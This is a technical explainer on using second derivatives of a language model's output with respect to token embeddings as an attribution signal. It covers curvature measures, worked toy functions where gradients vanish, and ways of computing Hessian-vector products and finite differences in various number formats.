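# Curvature of a language model's output with respect to its input embeddings as an attribution signal

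## What second derivatives with respect to token embeddings measure

Attribution methods for language models score each input token by how much it contributed to a given output. Many compute this score from the gradient, the vector of first derivatives, which measures how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly. A smaller group also uses second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient itself changes, usually called curvature. When a function has no curvature, the gradient at the starting point exactly predicts how the output changes, even over a large step. In a language model, second derivatives describe how the effect of one token changes as its own embedding or another token's embedding changes.

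### From tokens to a target score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model stores a vector of d numbers, called an embedding, for each vocabulary entry, and its first step is to look up the embedding of each input token. An input of T tokens becomes T embeddings, e₁ to e_T, which can be joined into one long vector X of Td numbers. Derivatives with respect to embeddings make sense because embeddings, unlike discrete tokens, are points in a continuous space and can shift by any small amount.

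Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out what follows in a decoder-only model, the GPT-like design. Each layer adds two things to the vector at every position: the output of an attention block, which mixes in information from that position and earlier ones, and the output of a feedforward network, which transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, y, by an unembedding matrix, and gets one raw score for every vocabulary entry. These raw scores are the logits. The target token is the output token whose score one wants to explain, and its logit, as Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, write it, is a dot product between y and the target's own row of the unembedding matrix. The softmax function then exponentiates all the logits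 and divides by their sum to get probabilities. Taking the logarithm for the target gives

log p_target = z_target − log Σₖ exp(zₖ),

where z stands for a logit and the sum runs over the vocabulary.

Either the target token's logit or its log-probability can serve as the target score f(X), and the choice matters more for curvature than for most other purposes. The logit depends on the target alone, but the log-probability also falls when a rival token's logit rises. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) differentiates the log-probability, and Semantic Scope (Liu and colleagues) differentiates the logit.

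### First derivatives as token scores

Differentiating f with respect to the embedding eᵢ gives a vector gᵢ of d numbers, which an attribution method must reduce to a single score for the token. Gradient saliency uses the vector's length, ‖gᵢ‖. To first order, this is the largest change in f that moving eᵢ by one unit of length in any direction can produce. Gradient-times-input uses the dot product gᵢ·eᵢ, which has a sign. It estimates how much f would drop if the token's embedding shrank to the zero vector, assuming f is linear between eᵢ and zero. This method is still in everyday use. For example, *ABLE* (2026) computes the dot product for every token of a question, with the log-probability of each answer option as f, because it needs only a single forward and backward pass.

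These simple first-order scores already find many of the right tokens, so any curvature term has to improve on them. Liu and colleagues zeroed the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens and summarised the fall in the correct token's log-probability as one figure, where more negative is better. With Llama-3.2 1B on a benchmark of predicting a passage's last word, the gradient norm scored −1.30 and gradient-times-input −1.28, against −0.26 for tokens picked at random.

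### The second-order expansion

Suppose each embedding eᵢ moves by δᵢ. Taylor's theorem then gives

f(X + δ) = f(X) + Σᵢ gᵢ·δᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢ'Hᵢⱼδⱼ + R,

where the prime marks a transpose and R is a remainder. The gradient methods stop after the first sum. The double sum contains the Hessian H, the matrix of all second derivatives of f with respect to the embeddings, with Td rows and Td columns. It divides naturally into token blocks of size d by d. The diagonal block Hᵢᵢ belongs to token i alone, and the cross block Hᵢⱼ belongs to the pair i and j.

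The block Hᵢⱼ is the rate of change of the gradient at token i with respect to token j's embedding. If token j's embedding moves by a small δⱼ, the gradient at token i changes by about Hᵢⱼδⱼ. So a diagonal block describes how a token's influence changes as its own embedding changes, and a cross block describes how its influence depends on another token's embedding.

When only token i changes, the expansion reduces to gᵢ·δᵢ + ½δᵢ'Hᵢᵢδᵢ. When tokens i and j both change, it also includes the term δᵢ'Hᵢⱼδⱼ (the half cancels because the pair occurs twice in the sum). This term is the interaction, the amount by which the joint effect differs from the sum of the two separate effects. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) illustrates it with the sentence "this movie was not bad", where a transformer trained on film reviews showed a positive interaction between "not" and "bad",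 although "bad" is a negative word.

Interactions are large enough to matter in some cases but not in others. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) intervened on several internal components of a model at once. On Qwen-2.5-7B, a calibrated map that added up the separate effects predicted held-out changes in refusal behaviour with an R² of 0.983, and adding pair terms brought no detectable gain. On GPT-2 small, a pair term between two groups of attention heads did help in a task where the model completes a sentence with one of two names. Both results come from finite interventions on internal components rather than from Hessian blocks over embeddings.

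The second-order approximation is accurate only when the remainder R is small. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study replacing an internal activation, for which the algebra is the same. If the Hessian changes along the path by at most L₃ per unit of distance, then R is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6. The usual transformer components are smooth enough for this bound to apply. The GeLU and SiLU activation functions have bounded third derivatives, softmax is smooth, and so is normalisation as long as its input has nonzero variance. (ReLU, an older activation function made of two straight pieces, has a second derivative of zero except where the pieces meet, where it is undefined.) When L₃ was estimated from three points on the path, the bound held in 82 per cent of cases in GPT-2 and 95 per cent in Gemma-2-2B.

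Even for a smooth function, the remainder R can be large. Doubling a step doubles the first-order term, quadruples the second-order term and multiplies the bound on R by eight. Swapping one word for another means moving from one embedding to another, and the distance between them may be large.

The Hessian's size is the practical obstacle. For T = 512 tokens and d = 4,096, it has about 2.1 million rows and 4.4 trillion entries, which would take up about 17.6 terabytes at four bytes each, for one prompt and one target token. The 512 diagonal blocks alone contain 8.6 billion numbers. Pramanik and colleagues, who run their method at this length, call forming the matrix infeasible. Methods in this area instead use Hessian-vector products, which multiply H by a chosen vector without forming H.

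This Hessian is taken with respect to the inputs, whereas the one in the optimisation literature holds second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the model's weights. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) estimates the spectrum of the weight Hessian for models of up to 100 billion parameters, and *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses its near-block-diagonal structure. Such findings do not carry over to token embeddings, although Pramanik and colleagues cite the latter paper in support of their method.

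### The sign of the curvature

H is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real. To second order, their signs determine whether the gradient's prediction is too low or too high. If all are positive, f bends upward in every direction and the prediction is too low, while if all are negative it is too high. If the signs are mixed, the sign of the error depends on the direction of the step.

For the log-probability, one part of the Hessian has a known sign. Differentiating the formula above twice gives

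∇² log p_target = ∇²z_target − Σₖ pₖ∇²zₖ − J'(diag(p) − pp')J,

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and J holds the first derivatives of all the logits. The term with J is the Gauss-Newton part. It comes from the softmax and needs no second derivatives of the network. Along a direction v it equals minus the variance, across the vocabulary, of the slopes of the logits in that direction, so it can only bend the log-probability downward. In a ReLU network the logits are locally linear and this part is all there is. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, prove that the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss in such a network has no negative eigenvalues; the loss is the log-probability with its sign flipped, so the log-probability has no positive ones. A transformer with smooth activations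 and attention keeps the terms in ∇²z, which may have either sign. Its Hessian is then free to be mixed.

When H has both positive and negative eigenvalues, the upward and downward bends can cancel, leaving a gradient-only estimate with no error. Pramanik and colleagues state a lemma that if every eigenvalue of H has magnitude at least μ, the error of this estimate is at least ½μ‖δ‖². The lemma holds when all the eigenvalues share a sign, but the function a² − b² is a counterexample to the general claim. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so by the lemma, the error for the step from (0, 0) to (1, 1) should be at least 2. In fact, the function is zero at both points and its gradient at the origin is zero, so the gradient's prediction is exact.

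### Three numbers that go by the name of curvature

Like a gradient vector, a block of 4,096 by 4,096 entries must be reduced to a single number before it can serve as a token score. Papers do this in three ways and often call each one "curvature". A two-by-two block is enough to show how their results can differ. In the table, diag(2, −2) means a block with those numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

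| Block | Curvature along (1, 0) | Curvature along (1, 1) | Trace | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, 2) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.83 |
| diag(2, −2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.83 |
| diag(−2, −2) | −2 | −4 | −4 | 2.83 |

Directional curvature is the number v'Hv for a chosen direction v. If v is the replacement's embedding minus the original's, half of this number is the second-order term that the gradient's estimate omits. The value is specific to one swap, so it changes with the replacement word. Zhang and Wang compute it for replacements of internal activations. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) give every component a coefficient that runs from 0 (untouched) to 1 (fully replaced) and differentiate with respect to those coefficients. A diagonal entry of their Hessian is therefore a directional curvature, not a diagonal entry of the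 Hessian over embeddings, and the two are easy to confuse when comparing papers. This curvature doesn't account for the whole error of the gradient estimate, because a full replacement also includes every higher-order term.

The trace of a block is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. Divided by d, it is the average directional curvature over all unit directions. Computing the trace doesn't require choosing a replacement token, and random probe vectors can estimate it with little compute. However, curvatures of opposite sign cancel, as in the middle row of the table, and nearly all the directions in the average lead to no actual token.

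Liu and colleagues measure how far the entire predicted distribution moves, as a KL divergence, when one embedding shifts slightly. The gradient of that divergence is zero at the unshifted input, and its Hessian is exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix without the minus sign. Every eigenvalue is therefore zero or positive, so they cannot cancel in the trace, which gives the average movement under small random shifts. Their Fisher Scope keeps only the leading direction of the softmax part, which takes one backward pass. In the last-word test on Llama-3.2 1B it scored −1.32, barely better than the gradient norm's −1.30, and keeping up to 256 directions helped only slightly.

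A norm of a block measures the size of its entries and ignores their signs. The Frobenius norm, for example, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Entries of opposite sign can't cancel, so it is zero only if the whole block is zero, and it works equally well for cross blocks. But all three rows of the table have the same norm. A large norm shows that the score bends strongly in at least one direction, but not whether a given replacement would raise or lower it. HETA's curvature term is also a norm of this kind, but uses absolute values instead of squares.

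These measures also have different units. Directional curvature for an actual replacement is a change in the target score, so it can be added directly to a gradient estimate. A trace or norm is a change in the score per squared unit of embedding length, so putting it on the same scale as gradient-times-input requires choosing a step size or weight.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients (IG), a widely used method, captures some curvature without computing second derivatives. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to handle functions that level off, where the output may have risen from 0 to 1 on the way to the input even though the gradient at the input is zero. IG averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input B, with embeddings bᵢ, to the real input X, and multiplies the average by the change in embedding.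 The score for token i is (eᵢ − bᵢ)·∫₀¹ gᵢ(B + α(X − B)) dα, which in practice takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. The scores add up to f(X) − f(B), a property called completeness. If f is quadratic, the integral equals gᵢ − ½ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ(eⱼ − bⱼ), with gᵢ taken at the real input, so IG already contains the second-order correction and splits each interaction equally between the two tokens. The 2017 paper's claim that its axioms make IG unique turned out to have counterexamples, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give sets of axioms that only IG satisfies. The baseline is the weak point for text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that an autoregressive model never learned to treat a zero embedding or a padding token as missing information, so the path starts from an input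 unlike those the model was trained on. Results are accordingly uneven. In tests by Liu and colleagues, IG did much worse than the gradient norm on Gemma-3 1B in last-word prediction (−0.69 against −1.64) but beat every other method on Gemma-3 4B in translation.

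## Small functions worked by hand: when curvature sees what the gradient misses

The case for second-order attribution rests largely on points where the gradient is zero or close to it. Pramanik and colleagues argue that second-order methods "remain informative even when gradients vanish", and that gradients and IG can both miss a token that matters. Whether second-order methods remain informative at these points depends on why the gradient vanishes. Functions of one or two variables are enough to show the difference, and their scores can be calculated exactly by hand. Each variable below stands for a token whose embedding is a single number, unless two variables share a token.

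### A zero gradient at a curved point

The function f(x) = x² has zero gradient at x = 0, so gradient saliency and gradient-times-input both assign the token a score of zero. Yet moving x by 1 in either direction raises f by 1. The second derivative, which is also the trace of this one-by-one Hessian block, is 2, so the second-order term ½ × 2 × 1² = 1 equals the change exactly. Pramanik and colleagues are right in this case, and their argument holds at any stationary point (a point of zero gradient) where the function still bends, whether it is a minimum, a maximum or a saddle.

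IG also works in this case with a different baseline. From a baseline of −1, the average gradient on the path to 0 is −1, and the score is −1, which matches the fall in f from 1 to 0.

A language model is unlikely to be in this situation by chance, because all of the thousands of components of a token's gradient would have to be zero at a point that isn't flat. The target score can force this, though, as the KL divergence of Liu and colleagues does. A more likely case is a nonzero gradient at right angles to the change in embedding. Let x and y be two coordinates of the same token and f = x + y². At the origin the gradient is (1, 0), so a replacement that moves the embedding by (0, 1) has a first-order effect of zero and a true effect of 1. The second-order term again supplies the missing 1. Gradient saliency still detects the token, but the gradient's estimate for this replacement is wrong.

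### A product has no diagonal curvature

Now let x and y be two different tokens and f = xy. At the origin both first derivatives are zero. The Hessian has zeros on its diagonal and 1 in both off-diagonal places:

H = [0 1; 1 0].

Moving either token alone changes nothing, while moving both by 1 raises f by 1, so the whole increase comes from their interaction. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) defines pairwise interaction as this off-diagonal entry, the mixed second derivative. The trace misses it, because it is zero for each token and for the whole matrix. A norm of the diagonal block misses it too, because the block itself is zero.

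Away from the origin, the gradient of the product f is nonzero. At (2, 3) it is (3, 2), so gradient-times-input gives each token a score of 6. Each score correctly gives the drop in f when that token alone is set to zero, but the scores sum to 12, while f is only 6. The cross term accounts for the difference. When both tokens are set to zero, the second-order expansion gives the exact change in f, −6 − 6 + (−2)(−3) = −6. The Hessian's two diagonal blocks contribute nothing to this correction.

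Diagonal blocks can also fail to show how tokens interact when they are not zero. Consider f = x² + y² + cxy. For any c, the diagonal entries of the Hessian are both 2, so the trace is 4. When both tokens move from 0 to 1, f changes by 2 + c. This change is 2 when c = 0 and the tokens act separately, but zero when c = −2 and the function is (x − y)². Any score computed only from the diagonal blocks is the same in both cases.

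Transformers contain products of this kind. An attention score is a dot product between a query from one position and a key from another, so in the first layer, leaving normalisation aside, the score between two different tokens has the form eᵢ'Meⱼ for some matrix M. The Hessian of this score has zero diagonal blocks, and its cross block is M. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, derive Hessian blocks for networks written as graphs of operations. They note that merging two inputs by addition creates no mixed second derivative, but a bilinear product can, even in a network whose activations are all ReLU. The softmax after the score adds some curvature to the diagonal blocks, but that curvature isn't a measure of M.

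This matters for HETA because Pramanik and colleagues credit its curvature term with capturing nonlinear interactions between tokens. The estimator in their main text probes one token's block and measures the result in that same block, so it gives zero for xy. A definition in their appendix sums over the token's full rows and would give each token 1, but it still can't identify which other token is involved in the interaction. That requires a score for each pair of tokens, which the Integrated Hessians of Janizek and colleagues provide.

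### Curvatures that cancel inside one token

When x and y are again coordinates of the same token's embedding, f = x² − y², the earlier counterexample to the lemma of Pramanik and colleagues, has zero gradient and zero Hessian trace at the origin. Yet a step of (1, 0) from there raises f by 1, and a step of (0, 1) lowers it by 1.

The function x² − y² is the product again in rotated coordinates. Setting u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2 turns it into 2uv, and rotating the axes never changes a trace. In practice, the result depends on whether the variables belong to the same token. If x and y were separate tokens, their traces would be 2 and −2, so both would be visible. In a real embedding, thousands of directions share one block, and positive and negative curvatures can cancel in its trace. Suppose half of 4,096 eigenvalues are 2 and the other half are −2. The average curvature is zero,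 and along a random unit direction it typically differs from zero by only about 0.04, although some directions have a curvature of 2.

A norm of the Hessian shows that the function bends, but it loses the sign of the curvature and is the same for every replacement. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that the gradient's error may be small along directions where curvatures cancel, and add that curvature terms are least needed there. The norm is no smaller for those directions. For the step (1, 1), the gradient's prediction is exact, but the Frobenius norm still gives the token a score of 2.83.

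### Flat regions

None of these three functions is flat at the origin, unlike the examples that Pramanik and colleagues give for vanishing gradients. Their appendix uses f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2). At the origin, the sum inside the ReLU is −2, so the output and the gradient are both zero. Yet moving to (2.1, 0) raises the output to 0.1, so a zero gradient does not make the input unimportant. That conclusion is correct, and the appendix then lists Hessian-based sensitivity among the signals that can capture what the gradient misses.

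In this example the Hessian is also exactly zero. The function is constant wherever x₁ + x₂ < 2, so its derivatives of every order are zero there. The Hessian's trace, norm and cross block are therefore all zero.

The appendix also presents an example as a failure of IG, with a baseline of (−1, −1) and the origin as input. The whole path stays in the inactive region, so the scores are zero. These scores are correct for what IG measures, because the output is zero at both ends of the path and there is no change to distribute. With the origin as baseline and (2.1, 0) as input, the path crosses the hinge. The gradient is 1 along the last 4.8 per cent of the path, and IG gives x₁ a score of 0.1, the entire change in output. The Hessian is zero at both ends of that path.

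In older illustrations of saturation, the second derivative is also zero where the gradient is zero. The standard one, which *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) repeats from the original IG paper, is 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. In *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan double an input and cap the result at 1. Pramanik and colleagues cite that paper in support of Hessian-based methods, but this capped function has no curvature on either side of the point where it reaches the cap, and the paper handles saturation by integrating gradients along a path.

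One can get a nonzero Hessian out of a ReLU by smoothing it. Averaging the Hessians at many noisy copies of the input is useless, as Torop and colleagues point out, because nearly every copy lands on a straight piece. They average the function itself over Gaussian noise and then differentiate twice. For the ReLU above, with noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, every entry of the smoothed Hessian at the origin is about 0.10. The smoothed gradient, however, is about 0.08 in each coordinate, so a first-order method with the same noise finds the input as well. What rescues both is that the noise reaches across the hinge. (Janizek and colleagues instead swap ReLU for the smooth softplus function before differentiating, and *H-Sets* (2026), an interaction method for image classifiers, uses another smooth substitute.)

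### The saturated softplus

Current language models mostly use smooth activations, which are never exactly flat. A fairer test is therefore the example in the main text of Pramanik and colleagues, the softplus f(z) = log(1 + e^z) at very negative z. At z = −10, its value, slope and second derivative are all about 4.54 × 10⁻⁵, because the function is almost identical to e^z there, and every derivative of e^z is e^z.

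Raising z by 12, to 2, increases the output to about 2.13. The gradient term gives a rise of 12 × 4.54 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.0005. The curvature term adds ½ × 12² × 4.54 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.0033, which brings the predicted output to about 0.004. Including curvature makes the estimated rise seven times larger, but it is still less than 0.2 per cent of the actual rise. Adding further terms wouldn't fix the estimate, because the Taylor series of softplus around −10 converges only for steps shorter than about 10.5.

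Pramanik and colleagues say that curvature drives the change in output when the gradient vanishes. This is true of the Hessian in their Taylor expansion, which is exact for any step because it takes the Hessian at some intermediate point ξ between the start and the end. But a score computed at the input uses the Hessian at −10. For this step ξ is about −3.46, and the second derivative there is 0.0295, roughly 650 times its value at −10. Nobody can locate ξ without already knowing how much the output changes.

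Curvature helps around the bend of the softplus. From z = −2 to z = 2 the function rises by exactly 2, of which the gradient predicts 0.48 and the second-order expansion 1.32. Curvature also helps with small steps in the tail. From z = −10 to z = −9 the gradient predicts 58 per cent of the rise and the second-order expansion 87 per cent, although the rise itself is less than 0.0001.

The near-equality of slope and curvature depends on the units, but changing the units doesn't solve saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, concludes that any purely local method is vulnerable to saturation, which it illustrates with 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1 and a baseline of 0. The output has risen by 0.993, but the slope is only 0.034. The second derivative is −0.168, five times the slope in size, yet the second-order estimate for taking x back to 0 is a fall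 of only 0.118. The gradient alone gives 0.034, and the actual fall is 0.993. Moving further into the plateau shrinks slope and curvature by the same factor, so their ratio stays at five as both approach zero. A Hessian taken at the input is as local as a gradient taken there, so it is vulnerable too. Multiplying by the input doesn't fix this, as *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) observed of gradient-times-input.

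The log-probability of a confident prediction has the same shape. Suppose only two output tokens are possible and the target's logit leads by s. The target's log-probability is −log(1 + e^(−s)), a softplus flipped over. At s = 10 the target has a probability of 0.99995, and the slope and second derivative in s are again about 4.54 × 10⁻⁵ in size. A replacement that cuts the lead by 12 lowers the probability to 0.12 and the log-probability by 2.13, but both derivatives are too small to predict this drop. *DLCFT* (2022), a paper on continual learning, derives that for any number of classes, every entry of the cross-entropy loss's Hessian with respect to the logits tends to zero as the target's lead over the other logits grows.

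As the target token's probability p approaches 1, the derivatives of log p with respect to the embeddings shrink. In the two-token case, the gradient is (1 − p) times the gradient of the logit lead s, and both parts of the Hessian carry the same factor 1 − p. This factor is the same for every input token, so it doesn't change their ranking by gradient or by curvature. It does matter for a method such as HETA, which adds curvature at a fixed weight to the measured effect of masking a token, because the masking effect need not shrink. Using the logit lead as the target score would remove this source of saturation, but not saturation inside the network.

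### A two-way attention weight

The softmax in attention saturates at both ends. With two positions to attend to, the weight on the first is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is now the difference between their attention scores. The slope of p with respect to s is p(1 − p), and the second derivative is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (2024), a theoretical study of the transformer's Hessian, finds the same factor of 1 − 2p for attention over two tokens.

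| Score difference s | Weight p | Slope | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| −1.32 | 0.211 | 0.167 | 0.096 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | −0.00005 |

The second derivative is the slope multiplied by 1 − 2p, which lies between −1 and 1, so curvature in s never exceeds the slope in size. Its magnitude peaks at 0.096 and falls to zero at p = 0.5, where the weight is most sensitive to the score. Ranking attention heads by curvature alone would therefore put an evenly split head last.

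The Hessian with respect to the embeddings has a second term, p(1 − p) times the Hessian of s, because s is itself a product of queries and keys. So an even split doesn't make the whole embedding Hessian vanish. But this term also contains the factor p(1 − p), so it shrinks along with the slope when the head saturates.

Even where curvature is largest, including it can make the estimate worse. Raising s by 6 from −1.32 increases the weight from 0.21 to 0.99, a rise of 0.78. The gradient predicts a rise of 1.00, and the second-order expansion predicts 2.73, which would put the weight at nearly 3 when it can't exceed 1. Zhang and Wang describe this overshoot for large replacements of internal activations, where the terms beyond the second order dominate.

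Saturated attention causes problems in real models too. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared attribution patching with activation patching on Pythia-12B and found that the gradient-based estimate ranked many keys and queries low even though their true effect was large. In many of these cases, the replacement substantially changed an attention weight. Their fix recomputes the attention softmax with the replacement key or query, takes the actual change in the weights, and applies the gradient only to the computation after the softmax. It doesn't use curvature, and for all keys and queries together it takes less compute than two forward passes.

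*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that a position with a small attention weight α gains a large one only once its score has risen by about log(1/α), if the other scores stay fixed. For α = 4.54 × 10⁻⁵, that rise is 10. A rise of 8 takes the weight to 0.12 and a rise of 12 takes it to 0.88, but the second-order expansion gives 0.004 for the rise of 12, as it did for softplus.

Their measurements also suggest that such jumps account for only a small part of the effect of ordinary replacements. In six models of up to a billion parameters, Tanyel and Ayvaz copied whole internal states from one input's run into another's. When they froze all later attention weights, the copied states kept 90 per cent of their summed effect on the output. This total covers many sites and tasks, so the weights may still matter a great deal in individual heads, like the ones Kramár and colleagues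 found.

In the table, "yes" means a score is clearly different from zero at the given point. The last column applies only to functions of two tokens, and the ReLU's two inputs count as two tokens.

| Function and point | Gradient | Trace of own block | Norm of own block | Cross block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² at 0 | no | yes | yes | – |
| xy at (0, 0), two tokens | no | no | no | yes |
| x² − y² at (0, 0), one token | no | no | yes, without sign | – |
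| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0, 0) | no | no | no | no |
| Softplus at −10 | no | no | no | – |
| Two-way softmax at p = 0.00005, as a function of s | no | no | no | – |
| Two-way softmax at p = 0.5, as a function of s | yes | no | no | – |

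## Computing Hessian-vector products through a transformer

A language model's Hessian has too many entries to write out in full, but multiplying it by one chosen vector takes only a few times as long as computing a gradient. The result is a Hessian-vector product (HVP), a vector with one number for every input coordinate. Standard software can compute it exactly, although the fast attention code in current models often doesn't support the calculation.

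### The gradient of a slope

Let g(X) be the gradient of the target score f, and let v be a fixed vector with as many entries as X. The dot product g(X)·v is the slope of f in the direction v. It is a single number that depends on X, so it has a gradient of its own. Entry a of that gradient is Σ_b v_b ∂²f/∂x_a∂x_b, which is also entry a of Hv. Therefore

Hv = ∇(g·v).

Zhang and Wang credit this method to Barak Pearlmutter's 1994 paper *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, as do Bolshim and Kugaevskikh. The function f = x²y illustrates the method. Its gradient g is (2xy, x²). With v = (1, 0), the slope g·v is 2xy, and the gradient of that slope is (2y, 2x), which is the first column of the Hessian, computed without using the second.

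The vector v must stay constant during the second differentiation. When v = e′ − e, the change from the current embedding e to a replacement e′, it depends on e. If the program differentiates v too, the product rule adds −g to the answer. Detaching v from the computation graph beforehand prevents this.

### Two orders of differentiation

Automatic differentiation has two modes. Reverse mode, or backpropagation, runs the model, stores the intermediate values, and then works back from the output to compute the whole gradient in one pass. Forward mode takes a direction at the input and computes each intermediate value together with its rate of change in that direction.

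Reverse-over-reverse differentiation uses backpropagation twice. In the style of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, it looks like this for a model that receives embeddings instead of token ids:

```
E = embedding_table[token_ids].detach()   # T rows, d columns
E.requires_grad = True
logits = model(input_embeddings=E)        # skips the table lookup
f = log_softmax(logits[last])[target]
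g = grad(f, E, create_graph=True)         # first backward pass
s = sum(g * V)                            # V has E's shape, constant
HV = grad(s, E)                           # second backward pass
```

The option `create_graph=True` makes the library record the operations of the first backward pass. Without that record, g has no link back to E and can't be differentiated with respect to it.

V determines which token blocks of the Hessian contribute to the product. If row i of V is v and all other rows are zero, row j of the result is Hⱼᵢv. A single product therefore covers token i's diagonal block and all its cross blocks, but only in the direction v. The dot product of v with row i of the result is the directional curvature v'Hᵢᵢv. If several rows of V are nonzero, row i of the result is Σⱼ Hᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is row j of V. This sum mixes the diagonal contribution with the cross terms, and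 one product cannot separate them.

Forward-over-reverse differentiation starts from another way to write the same product, as the derivative of ∇f(X + αv) with respect to α at α = 0:

```
def gradient(E):
    return grad(score, E)                 # ordinary backpropagation
g, HV = jvp(gradient, E, V)               # forward mode through all of it
```

Here `jvp` stands for Jacobian-vector product, the quantity that forward mode computes. The program runs the forward and backward passes once, computing each value together with its rate of change along V. It doesn't need to record the backward pass for a second reverse pass. *The Autodiff Cookbook*, in the documentation for JAX, Google's automatic differentiation library, introduces the reverse-only version first and calls combining forward and reverse mode "even more efficient".

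### Time and memory

*How to compute Hessian-vector products?* (Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues, 2024) notes that an HVP in theory takes the same compute as a gradient, to within a small factor. The user albanD estimates this factor in a PyTorch forum thread, *Efficient O(N) Hessian Vector Product with Pearlmutter trick*. If a forward pass takes compute C, the first backward pass also takes C, and the second takes 2C because it goes back through both earlier passes. The total is 4C, compared with 2C for a gradient. Mixing forward-mode and reverse-mode differentiation reduces it to 3C.

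The measured running time is somewhat higher. On one L40S graphics processor, Zhang and Wang needed 0.8 seconds per prompt for a gradient-based estimate on Pythia-410M and 2.2 seconds with the HVP correction. On Pythia-2.8B the times were 3.1 and 8.9 seconds. The correction does need "only one additional backward pass", as they write in their abstract, but the additional work took nearly twice as long as the gradient-based estimate itself.

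Differentiating with respect to embeddings saves some time because the program can skip the gradients of the weights. With weight gradients switched off, Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for a backward pass on one example. The recorded graph can be reused, so each further direction for the same prompt only requires repeating the second backward pass. The exact trace of one token's block still takes one product per embedding dimension, or 4,096 products when d = 4,096, so practical methods estimate it with random probes.

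Memory is the tighter limit, because reverse-over-reverse differentiation has to keep the intermediate values of both the forward pass and the first backward pass. If the program stores the attention weights in full, the number of these values grows with the square of the prompt length. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers with 32 attention heads each, so at 4,096 tokens one full set of attention weights has 8.6 billion numbers, or 17 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the method keeps several arrays of that size. At 512 tokens, one set takes only 0.27 gigabytes.

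### Finite differences

A simpler method computes the gradient at two nearby points and divides the difference by the step:

Hv ≈ (g(X + εv) − g(X)) / ε.

The PyTorch library torch-secorder includes a version of it. Finite differences don't require differentiating a gradient, so they work with any model that supports ordinary backpropagation and need no more memory than backpropagation does.

Choosing ε is difficult. If the step is too large, the Hessian changes over the step, and the formula returns the vector's product with the average Hessian instead of the Hessian at the input. If the step is too small, the two gradients agree in almost all their digits, and dividing their difference by ε magnifies its rounding error. Erramilli derives the same trade-off for finite interventions on a model's components, where one error term grows with the size of the intervention and another is a fixed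 error divided by that size.

The function f(x) = e^x shows how much the number format matters. At x = 0, its gradient and second derivative are both 1. Suppose every operation is exact except for storing the gradient. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers are about 0.00000012 apart in 32-bit floating point (float32), 0.00098 apart in float16 and 0.0078 apart in bfloat16, the last two being the common 16-bit formats. The table gives the estimated second derivative.

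| Step ε | float32 | float16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0517 | 1.0547 | 1.0156 |
| 0.01 | 1.0050 | 0.9766 | 0.7813 |
| 0.001 | 1.0005 | 0.9766 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0002 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9537 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.00000001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At ε = 0.001, the shifted gradient of 1.0010 rounds to 1 in bfloat16, so the estimated curvature is zero. The step that best balances rounding error against the error from a large step is about 0.0003 in float32, with a worst-case error of about 0.03 per cent; about 0.03 in float16, with an error of 3 per cent; and 0.09 in bfloat16, with an error of 9 per cent. Using the gradients at X + εv and X − εv instead cancels the leading term of the large-step error and reduces the worst-case error in bfloat16 to about 3 per cent, but with a step of 0.23.

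Steps of this size are a problem for embeddings because the embedding moves by ε times the length of v. A vector of 4,096 entries of +1 or −1 has length 64, so ε = 0.09 moves the embedding by 5.8.

A transformer also rounds at many intermediate steps, and *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) studies one consequence. For each query, the exact derivatives with respect to the attention scores sum to zero, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. Rounding in bfloat16 can make this sum nonzero, which adds a false component to the query's gradient along the keys' average direction. A finite difference would divide any such error by ε.

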